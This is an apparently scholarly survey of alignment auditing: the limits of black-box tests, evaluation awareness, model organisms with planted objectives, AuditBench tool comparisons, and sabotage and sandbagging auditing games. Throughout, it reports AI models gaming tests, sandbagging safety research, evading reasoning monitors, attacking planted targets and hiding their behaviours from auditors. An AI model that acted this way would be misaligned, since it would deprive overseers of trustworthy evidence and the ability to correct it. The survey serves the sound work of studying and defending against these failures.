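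Summerfield and colleagues do not deny that models could scheme, and they praise experiments with good controls. Järviniemi and colleagues, from the same institute, answered some of the earlier paper's criticisms in later factor experiments by randomizing conditions and preregistering the main analyses.

### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

People usually infer an animal's beliefs by assuming they know what it wants. A dog that runs to an empty bowl presumably wants food and believes it is about to get some. Smith and colleagues point out that with a language model, both the belief and the goal are uncertain, so many combinations of the two explain the same action.

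Suppose an auditor thinks an assistant is equally likely to want to help or to want approval, and equally likely to believe a user's plan is good or bad. Each of the four combinations has a probability of one quarter. The assistant praises the plan, which rules out only the combination of wanting to help and believing the plan is bad. The probability that the assistant wants approval therefore rises from one half to two thirds. If the auditor already knew that the assistant thought the plan was bad, the same praise would show that the assistant wants approval.

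Asking the model about the plan in a neutral setting would reveal what it believed while talking to the user only if it held the same belief in both conversations. Smith and colleagues show that it may not. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting Gemini to admit otherwise, which suggests that the prompt had changed its belief. In another test, Gemini played a secret service agent who assures the president that some documents are safe despite a breach, and it described the agent's posture and gaze as a novelist might. It may have been writing fiction for a user who knew that it was fiction, in which case it was not trying to deceive anyone.

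Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act as well as talk, because an action that contradicts what a model has said is better evidence than two contradictory statements. But these cases are also harder to interpret, because complex tasks offer more innocent explanations for a contradiction.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose standards for research that describes AI failures in human terms. They distinguish three kinds of claim:

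- **Behavioural:** the model does something at a certain rate under stated conditions.
- **Functional:** the behaviour reliably has some effect, such as misleading people.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** a particular factor, such as an internal state or a training signal, produces the behaviour.

A claim about a model's objective needs to be tested with interventions that could prove it wrong, such as changing the model's incentives or disabling the supposed mechanism. Researchers have met this standard for refusals. They found a direction in several models' activations that seemed to control refusal, and when they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests but kept their general abilities.

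Gupta and colleagues also show that weaker evidence can easily mislead. Scoring the same responses with different judges and cut-offs changed the rate of "misaligned" answers from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. After a model was fine-tuned on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, so a similar rate after harmful training may be only weak evidence of misalignment. Probes for deception often flagged sarcasm and passages where someone else's lie was recited.

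One objection is that waiting for strong evidence could be disastrous, and that industries such as tobacco used demands for more research to delay regulation. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody presents it as proof of a motive.

### Auditing a model with several objectives or none

A model can appear to have stable preferences that do not govern its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes. For each model and subject, a single ranking predicted new choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy on average, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. The rankings may also depend on the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences shifted substantially when the same choices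 arose during different jobs, such as writing a news article or a video script. The shifts were largest for subjective matters, including self-preservation and trade-offs between harms. A neutral prompt produced another distinct set of preferences rather than an average of the others.

An auditor can still describe such a model by stating where each objective applies. Suppose an assistant praises weak work 80 per cent of the time in conversation and 10 per cent of the time when reviewing code. An audit that pools equal numbers of both would report 45 per cent, which is wrong for either use. Separate results would show that approval-seeking predicts the assistant's behaviour in conversation but not in code review. The developer could not use them to predict its behaviour in a third setting, such as medical advice.

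A model may also fail without pursuing anything consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. It found that variance tended to make up a larger share of errors on harder tasks. An auditor can separate the two by repeating each prompt. If a model is wrong 30 per cent of the time, it may fail on the same 30 per cent of prompts every time, or on a random 30 per cent of attempts at every prompt. A model that steadily pursued a wrong goal would produce the first pattern, but so would a model with a fixed habit or a gap in its knowledge.

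Finding no consistent goal does not make a model safe, since random errors can also cause serious accidents. But the finding does affect which precautions will work. Running a task several times and comparing the answers will catch many random errors, but not a wrong aim that the model pursues every time.

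## When behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

An auditor sees a model only in situations the auditor sets up, and the model may behave differently in ordinary use. One possible reason is that the test prompts differ from the prompts users send. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow. A customer in a snowy region drives through snow on nearly every trip, so the tests provide little evidence about that customer's safety.

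The other possible reason is evaluation awareness, where a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, such as an unusual prompt format or an implausible scenario. This dependence need not be deliberate. A model may have learned habits that work only in familiar formats, or it may pursue one aim in tests and another in use. Either kind of model can look well behaved in the tests.

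### Models that the same tests cannot separate

Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about what a model aims at. Each gives a probability to every possible set of test results D. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if

P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every D,

then no analysis of the results can tell the two hypotheses apart. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so the auditor's odds never move from where they started, even if the auditor repeats the same tests a million times.

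Most of the theorem's result follows from the definitions. The theorem assumes that two hypotheses agree in every tested situation and disagree somewhere else, and such a pair can exist for any finite set of tests. Testing a heating system in July has the same limitation, because a working boiler and a broken one both stay off.

Santos-Grueiro's contribution is to let a model's behaviour depend on cues about whether it is being tested. The paper writes the policy as π(a | h, z), where h is the conversation so far, a is the next response and z is any information that helps to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Such a model could answer the same question differently in the two settings. Asking more questions would fill the gaps in an audit if behaviour depended only on the question, but here the auditor would also have to remove the signs of a test or find another kind of evidence.

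In one simulation, agents had to cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails marked the bridge in every test layout, but in only half of the layouts in the simulated deployment. One agent always avoided the lava, while the other took a risky shortcut when it saw no guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In deployment, their failure rates were 0.024 and 48.4 per cent. A third kind of agent, which needs the guardrails to find its way, would also do well in the tests and badly in deployment. Even a failure in deployment would therefore not show whether the agent had a different aim or was just bad at navigating.

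Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to behave differently when tested, which shows that such models can exist but not that ordinary training produces them. Tests can still find failures, and a failure is evidence whatever caused it. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that tests are useless or that good behaviour implies deception.

### How far behaviour can diverge

A model cannot treat tests differently if they look exactly like ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro extends this to tests that look only slightly different. Suppose a model is equally likely to be in a test or in use, and let I be the mutual information between what it observes and which of the two it is in, calculated with natural logarithms. Then the probability of any response can differ between tests and use by at most

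√(2I).

Suppose a phrase appears in 60 per cent of test prompts and 40 per cent of real ones, and the prompts are otherwise alike. Then I is about 0.02 and the limit is about 0.20, so an assistant that flatters users in 10 per cent of tests could flatter them in at most about 30 per cent of real conversations. If the phrase appears in every test and never in use, I is 0.69 and the formula gives 1.18, which sets no limit because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

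To use this bound, an auditor needs to know the most that any model could learn from the prompts about whether it is being tested. Measuring how well one detector separates tests from real use gives only a minimum for this amount, because a better detector might exist. Even when the value of I is high, a model that could behave differently in tests may not do so.

### The error that remains after random testing

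Srivastava calculates how badly an auditor can misjudge a model whose harmful behaviour is rare in tests and common in use. Some condition triggers the behaviour, and without it the model responds exactly as a safe one would. The condition holds with probability ε for a test prompt and δ for a deployment prompt. L is the difference in average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, between prompts that trigger the behaviour and prompts that do not. The auditor draws m test prompts at random and estimates the model's average loss in deployment. Whatever method the auditor uses, the worst-case expected error is at least

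(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

"Expected" means averaged over the random choice of prompts, and "worst-case" means for the model, safe or unsafe, that the method handles less well. The table uses ε = 1/10,000, δ = 0.5 and L = 1.

| Test prompts | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once | Minimum worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.05 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.006 |

The figure of 30,000 is the zero-failure bound of 3/n in reverse.

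In the proof, a coin toss decides whether the auditor receives the safe model or the unsafe one. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the prompts triggers the behaviour, and the two models give the same answers. The auditor then has to guess, and half the time the estimate will be closer to the wrong model's loss. Because the two losses differ by δL, such an estimate is off by at least δL/2. Multiplying (1 − ε)ᵐ, 1/2 and δL/2 gives the bound.

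This argument counts only the estimates on the wrong side, so it understates the auditor's error. When the two models give the same answers, the auditor must give the same estimate for both, and its errors for the two models add up to at least δL. The average error is therefore at least δL/2, which doubles the bound to about 0.23 for 1,000 prompts. If the safe model's loss is 0 and the unsafe model's is 0.5, an auditor who ran no tests and always answered 0.25 would be off by 0.25, so the thousand tests reduce the average error by at most about 0.02.

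A real auditor is in a worse position than the auditor in the proof, who knows in advance what the unsafe model would do in deployment. If the behaviour turns up once in 10,000 test prompts, its rate in deployment might be 1 in 10,000 or one half. With more test prompts, the auditor could estimate ε more precisely, but δ would still be unknown. Five prompts drawn from deployment would reveal a behaviour with δ = 0.5 about 97 per cent of the time, provided the model did not react to other signs of a test.

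### Letting the auditor choose the prompts

Auditors often choose each prompt in the light of earlier answers. For this adaptive testing, Srivastava proves that the worst-case expected error is at least

(εL / 4) · (1 − mε).

With the same figures and 1,000 prompts, this bound is about 0.00002, some 5,000 times smaller than the bound for random testing. It is smaller because the proof must cover auditors who choose their prompts cleverly. The proof therefore places the triggers at random among all possible prompts, so that any prompt the auditor chooses has the same chance ε of being one. This makes the behaviour, on average, just as rare in deployment, so the safe and unsafe models differ in expected loss by only εL.

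The theorem therefore does not show that an adaptive auditor would miss a behaviour that affects half of real use. Srivastava obtains a large gap for adaptive testing only by adding cryptographic assumptions and supposing that the deployment environment contains secret information the auditor lacks. When a behaviour is common in use for ordinary reasons, the prompts that trigger it usually share some feature, as the snowy journeys do, and an auditor has a reasonable chance of thinking of that feature.

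### What access to the model's internals adds

Two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour may predict different internal activity. If they do, the indistinguishability theorem does not apply to an auditor who can record that activity. Santos-Grueiro presents this as a reason to collect internal evidence, but does not claim that current tools are good enough for guarantees.

Srivastava calculates how much data is enough for an auditor with a probe that reads a model's activations and reports whether the harmful condition holds. Let γ be the probe's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate. A probe that guesses has γ = 0 and a perfect one has γ = 1. To estimate the deployment loss to within r, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, it is enough to have

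m = 18 / (γ²r²) · ln(12/η)

prompts from deployment and the same number from the tests. For γ = 0.8, r = 0.1 and η = 0.05, that is about 15,400 of each.

The formula does not include the rate ε, so it holds however rare the behaviour is in tests, provided that the auditor has a random sample of deployment prompts and knows the probe's error rates. However, measuring those error rates requires labelled examples of the condition that the auditor is trying to find.

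The deployment prompts also make the probe unnecessary in this setting. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava's own proof uses, an auditor could reach the same accuracy by averaging the scores of the model's responses to 185 of these prompts. The paper's method for combining the probe with the losses is also wrong in general. For example, if the harmful condition holds for 10 per cent of prompts, and the loss is 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise, the true average loss is 0.1. With a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not the condition holds, the paper's formula gives about 0.012, even with unlimited data. The number of prompts the paper states is still enough, because simple averaging always needs fewer.

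In Srivastava's model, the trigger depends only on the prompt. The case for internal access is stronger when the trigger can depend on something else. If a language model can recognise a test even when the prompts come from real users, its responses may not represent its behaviour in use, and its activations could contain evidence that is missing from those responses.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

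An auditor can ask whether a model can tell tests from real use, whether it considers the question without being asked, and whether its conclusion changes its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures only the first, by asking models to classify transcripts. It leaves out the other two, which it calls a nascent measurement problem. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which the best of nine leading models had an AUC of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. For transcripts of models acting as agents, the figure was 0.95.

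Researchers can also check whether a model's activations differ between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple probes on the activations of six models. In every model, a probe on the best layer separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7. But the two kinds of prompt differ in subject and style, and a probe could detect those differences even if they don't affect the model's behaviour.

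Developers usually report how often a model mentions the possibility of a test in its written reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) gives a judge model a graded scale for this. A confident statement that the user is testing the model scores higher than a hedged one, and remarks about a "sandbox" or a simulated environment also count. This measure misses models that react to a test without mentioning it. It can also overstate the problem, since a model may remark that a scenario looks artificial without behaving any differently.

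OpenAI distinguishes *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from the narrower case of *oversight gaming*, in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result was supposed to show. Only oversight gaming makes a test score misleading, but it is harder to establish because auditors must judge what the model would otherwise have done.

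### Recent models

In October 2025, Nolan's *'I think you're testing me'* reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. This problem has since become central to how outsiders interpret developers' safety results.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. The publication Transformer reported that Astra mentioned tests much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it generally puts less of its thinking into words. The true rate of evaluation awareness may therefore be higher. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either that it was aligned or that it was misaligned.

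Evaluation awareness can lower an audit's sensitivity. In the invented example, if half of the models with a wrong objective recognised the audit as a test and behaved like sound models, sensitivity would fall from 80 to 42.5 per cent. A clean result would then lower the probability of a wrong objective from 10 to 6.3 per cent, instead of to 2.3 per cent. A flag would still raise it to 49 per cent.

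One of OpenAI's main pieces of alignment evidence shows how hard it is to tell whether behaviour in a particular test will carry over to use. The company gave models very difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, in the software that ran the test. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test, though its training did penalise cheating on other tasks.

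*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the situation is contrived and that Astra probably recognised this, since it reasoned about grading in at least half of the runs. Those runs are weak evidence of restraint. But Astra did not attack the target in the other runs either, so its written reasoning about grading cannot explain the whole result. It might still have recognised the test without writing so, and the scores alone cannot rule that out.

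The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests have become more misleading. He may be right, but the scores would also be similar if the model had only begun to mention tests more often and had otherwise stayed the same. To distinguish these explanations, an auditor would have to vary the signs of a test while keeping the task fixed, and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

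Mowshowitz also suspects that the model underperformed on some tests of biological knowledge because it detected that it was being tested. The evidence is thin. OpenAI's tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while one outside group found large improvements and another found both gains and losses. Differences between the tests could explain the conflicting results.

### Evidence from outside the tests

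Srivastava's bounds describe the worst model an adversary could construct, and the paper does not claim that typical trained models resemble it. An auditor with a justified prior can often do better than these bounds. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of being the unsafe one in the earlier example, with a loss of 0.5 in deployment, and otherwise has a loss of 0. After 1,000 clean tests, an auditor who estimates a loss of 0 will be wrong by 0.009 on average. The error is still 0.5 if the model is unsafe, and the average is only as reliable as the 2 per cent estimate used to calculate it.

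Training records can give an auditor reason to expect a model to behave differently in use than in tests, for instance if the developer rewarded good conduct only in settings that looked just like the tests. Records can also rule out some explanations for a good score. OpenAI built several of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have learned the right answers to them, although it might still have recognised them as tests.

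Auditors can also make test prompts more like real ones. OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and had a judge look for misaligned behaviour. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious behaviour. Real tasks reduce the difference between ε and δ, but only for users like those in the sample, and OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from its customers'. The judge also relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning.

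After release, the developer can observe δ directly. If a harmful behaviour affects half of all prompts, even a monitor that catches one instance in ten will probably flag it within 60 prompts, assuming its misses are independent. For this reason, OpenAI monitors all use of Astra with software tools. But monitoring finds a problem only after users have encountered it, and a monitor can consistently miss some behaviours. Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* how OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra underperforming on safety research in their everyday work. The company's monitors had not flagged the underperformance in most of those sessions.

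## Audits of models whose objective is known

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by training a model to pursue a wrong objective they chose, then asking investigators who do not know the objective to find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study to learn about other species.

### A model that tries to please reward models

For a study it published in March 2025, Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described the errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

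The model also exploited the other five, along with new errors it learned about only during testing. A model with 47 separate habits would have had no reason to do this. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that the model had learned that reward models favour them, so Anthropic concluded that the model's objective was to get high scores from reward models.

The model's behaviour on the five held-out errors is good evidence that it has a general aim, but that aim may not be to get high scores. The documents also described AI assistants exploiting the errors, so the model might have learned only to act like those assistants. Its behaviour on the new errors is better evidence that it pursues high scores, because the documents did not mention them. The researchers could also have told the model that reward models no longer favour chocolate. A model that pursues high scores should then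 leave chocolate out, while one that imitates the documents might not.

Whether a model acquires a general aim also depends on how researchers train it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and again held back five errors from training. A model trained on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses also exploited the held-out errors, but one trained only to imitate high-scoring responses did not.

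### What the blind teams found

Four teams investigated Anthropic's model. After an open-ended investigation, the researchers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list those errors. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could investigate only the model itself, failed.

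The teams started by chatting with the model and recording its odd responses. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also used prefilling, writing the start of the model's answer and letting it continue. When the prefilled text resembled a private note about what not to mention, the continuation sometimes mentioned reward models. Some teams used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active inside the model.

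The teams' breakthrough was finding the few training documents that described the errors. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. The fastest team took 90 minutes and needed only one researcher. It gave the model a sentence describing an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", and one of the features this activated led the team to the documents.

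Four teams are too few to show that auditors need training data, and the teams that had it were at an advantage because its documents contained the answer. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and notes that a real model's training data may not include a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools later won the same game 42 per cent of the time.

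### Testing the techniques separately

Anthropic then studied eight auditing techniques with researchers who knew the model's objective. An ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the fastest team's sentence found the documents as well as the team's own method had, so the team's apparent success in extracting knowledge that the model was hiding may not have required access to that knowledge.

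The sparse autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a symptom. Searching the data with a chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model was writing the recipe represented errors in reward models. The researchers switched these features on and off and established that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

Another technique was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, because it might conceal less in that role than as the assistant. In 1.2 per cent of samples, this revealed information about the errors. Asking the model to continue a third-person description of the assistant's strange behaviour revealed such information in 11.4 per cent. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried both techniques on their replication, the rates were close to zero. A technique can therefore work on one model and fail on another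 trained towards the same objective.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to compare auditing techniques on more than one model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Within each half, the researchers made some models more resistant to confessing than others.

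The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team tested 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs per model for each set. The table gives the main results.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
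| Chat and text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside any conversation, and in user sampling, it writes the user's messages. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. Petri is an automated auditor that tries many scenarios. Honesty steering shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

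The success rate depended at least as much on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group, which was trained on documents and had the weaker resistance to confessing. It was 22.2 per cent for the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger resistance. In that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

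Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, it must have succeeded only about 31 per cent of the time on models trained on conversations. A model that learned its behaviour from documents will often reveal it when asked to write another document, but an auditor can't assume that a real model learned its objective that way.

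### Why accurate evidence often failed to help

Many tools produced accurate clues that did not improve the agent's results, partly because the agent hardly used some of the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could prefill the start of the model's response, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. With Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and it spent time on wrong suggestions from Petri, such as self-preservation. It found models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found models that care strongly about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

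The agent also had trouble turning clues into the right hypothesis. One model secretly wrote programs that worked only on the test cases. A sparse autoencoder provided a relevant clue, features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Recognising that a clue fits a known answer is much easier than working out the answer from the clue, so testing a tool by asking whether its output contains good evidence can overstate its value.

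### Prompting against interpretability

The three best tools used only prompts and responses. On the easiest models, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. The most useful of these were activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in words) and a form of steering based on prefilled confessions. On models that strongly resisted confessing, the agent did slightly worse with interpretability tools than with chat alone.

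The scaffolded prompting tools had an advantage because a second model wrote the varied prompts that the agent failed to write itself. Averaged over the four groups of models, the prompting tools without scaffolding did about as well as chat alone, and so did the five interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder, activation oracle and another tool that decodes activations into words all used the same 50 general prompts. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of one subject might leave little trace in the model's response to a general prompt such as "What is your goal?" The advantage therefore does not show that a model's outputs contain more information about hidden behaviour than its activations.

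Interpretability tools did sometimes improve results substantially. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Adding the sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and activation oracles raised it to 14, but scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each reached 15. The comparison would be fairer if the interpretability tools could vary their prompts as widely as the scaffolded tools. A more capable agent might also make better use of every tool.

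### Later methods on the same models

Fine-tuning can make a model describe its own hidden behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that made all of them report what they had learned. With this add-on, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time. The paper compares this with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. But scaffolded text completion reached 58 per cent after Sheshadri and colleagues corrected a fault in some of the AuditBench models, so most of the lead may have disappeared.

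The add-on also got the replicated version of Anthropic's model to report 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. The model never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the add-on to report one behaviour per model, which may be why the model reported individual behaviours but not their common cause. An auditor who knew only those 16 behaviours would not know to expect the other 36.

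Other methods compare a model with its baseline. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes one that keeps only the largest component of the change in the model's weights. This method substantially improved results on AuditBench's document-trained models but hardly helped with those trained on conversations. Scaffolded text completion had the same weakness, so combining the two might add little.

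Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test whether a model learns a suspected behaviour unusually easily. They train it briefly on obvious examples of the behaviour while updating only a small share of its weights. A model that already has the hidden behaviour should learn faster than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from their baseline, even when the examples were merely related to the hidden behaviour. The team had selected these seven because they displayed their behaviour clearly, so the method might do worse on the rest.

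### What the success rates say about sensitivity

None of these percentages is the sensitivity of a real audit. The AuditBench agent always gives ten guesses, so it would also name ten supposed faults in a sound model. If an auditor treated any guess as a flag, the audit would flag every model, so its result would have a likelihood ratio of 1. To measure sensitivity, researchers would have to make the agent decide whether anything is wrong, and test it on sound models as well.

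Investigators in a game also know that the model has a fault. This gives them a reason to continue after a week of normal conversations, when a team in an ordinary audit might stop. It probably makes them more likely to find the fault, but also more likely to see faults that are not there.

Repeating an audit with the same tools would also add less than the success rates suggest, because audits by chat find some behaviours nearly every time and others almost never, as with the ten tests that shared a blind spot.

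These audits also don't provide a single success rate that applies to real models. Suppose a real audit caught wrong objectives as often as scaffolded text completion succeeded on the easiest models, and had the false-alarm rate of 5 per cent used earlier. A clean result would lower the probability of a wrong objective from 10 per cent to 1.5 per cent. If the audit instead caught wrong objectives at the 22 per cent average rate for the hardest models, a clean result would lower the probability only to 8.3 per cent. An auditor who does not know which group a real model resembles should not rely on the overall average, because that average depends on how many models of each kind the researchers chose to build.

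AuditBench also measures whether an agent can find a behaviour, not the objective behind it. An agent that correctly reported flattery would succeed even if it didn't explain why the model flatters.

### Planted and naturally acquired objectives

Planting a behaviour can make it unrealistically easy to find. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that a model and its baseline assign to the next word in ordinary web text. A model trained on false facts about baking may assign a higher probability to "cake" than its baseline does, even in text unrelated to baking. Mixing unrelated text into the training weakens this trace, and an earlier method based on activations then worked less well. An objective that emerged gradually from long and varied training might leave an even fainter trace.

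Planting a behaviour in a model can also damage the model, making the behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models trained to use a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car. One model had been trained only to answer yes or no, so it gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. In another set of 19 models, a tool that decodes activations into words revealed the planted behaviour more often in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The tool's success rate on damaged models may therefore underestimate how well it would work on a normal one.

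Behaviours that researchers did not plant are a better test, though few are understood well enough to use. Kane and colleagues chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier search of many prompts had found this behaviour, but no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When the team updated 5 per cent of the adjustable weights, the false claims about code reached 64 per cent of the level produced by full fine-tuning, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. This suggests the method can detect at least one naturally acquired behaviour, but the auditor has to suspect it first.

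How long a model has had a behaviour also affects how often an audit detects it. Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on on two behaviours. It reported them in 22 and 26 per cent of responses when fine-tuning had introduced them after the add-on was built, but in 8 and 10 per cent when they were already present in the model used to build the add-on. Methods that look for recent changes may do worse on an objective that the model has had for longer.

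### False alarms on sound models

Every AuditBench model has something wrong with it, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an audit wrongly flags a sound model. The introspection add-on has a high false-alarm rate and often produces reports of behaviours from its training examples in models that lack them. With the add-on, 33.0 per cent of responses from two models that deliberately underperformed described some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8 per cent of responses from AuditBench models that did not. One such response is therefore only weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.

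In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind auditing game at Anthropic with five models. They trained three to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and the other two were harmless. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model.

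The automated auditor's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but this evidence was hard to notice among thousands of transcripts in which even the harmless models sometimes behaved oddly. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

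Five models are too few to give precise error rates. With no false alarms on two sound models, the 95 per cent upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 78 per cent. With all three saboteurs caught, the lower bound on sensitivity is 37 per cent, and that applies only to models that do not try to hide. Investigators did much worse in a game that Jordan Taylor and Joseph Bloom describe in *Auditing games for sandbagging*, where some models underperformed on purpose. They at first classified only one of five models correctly, counting both sound and unsound ones.
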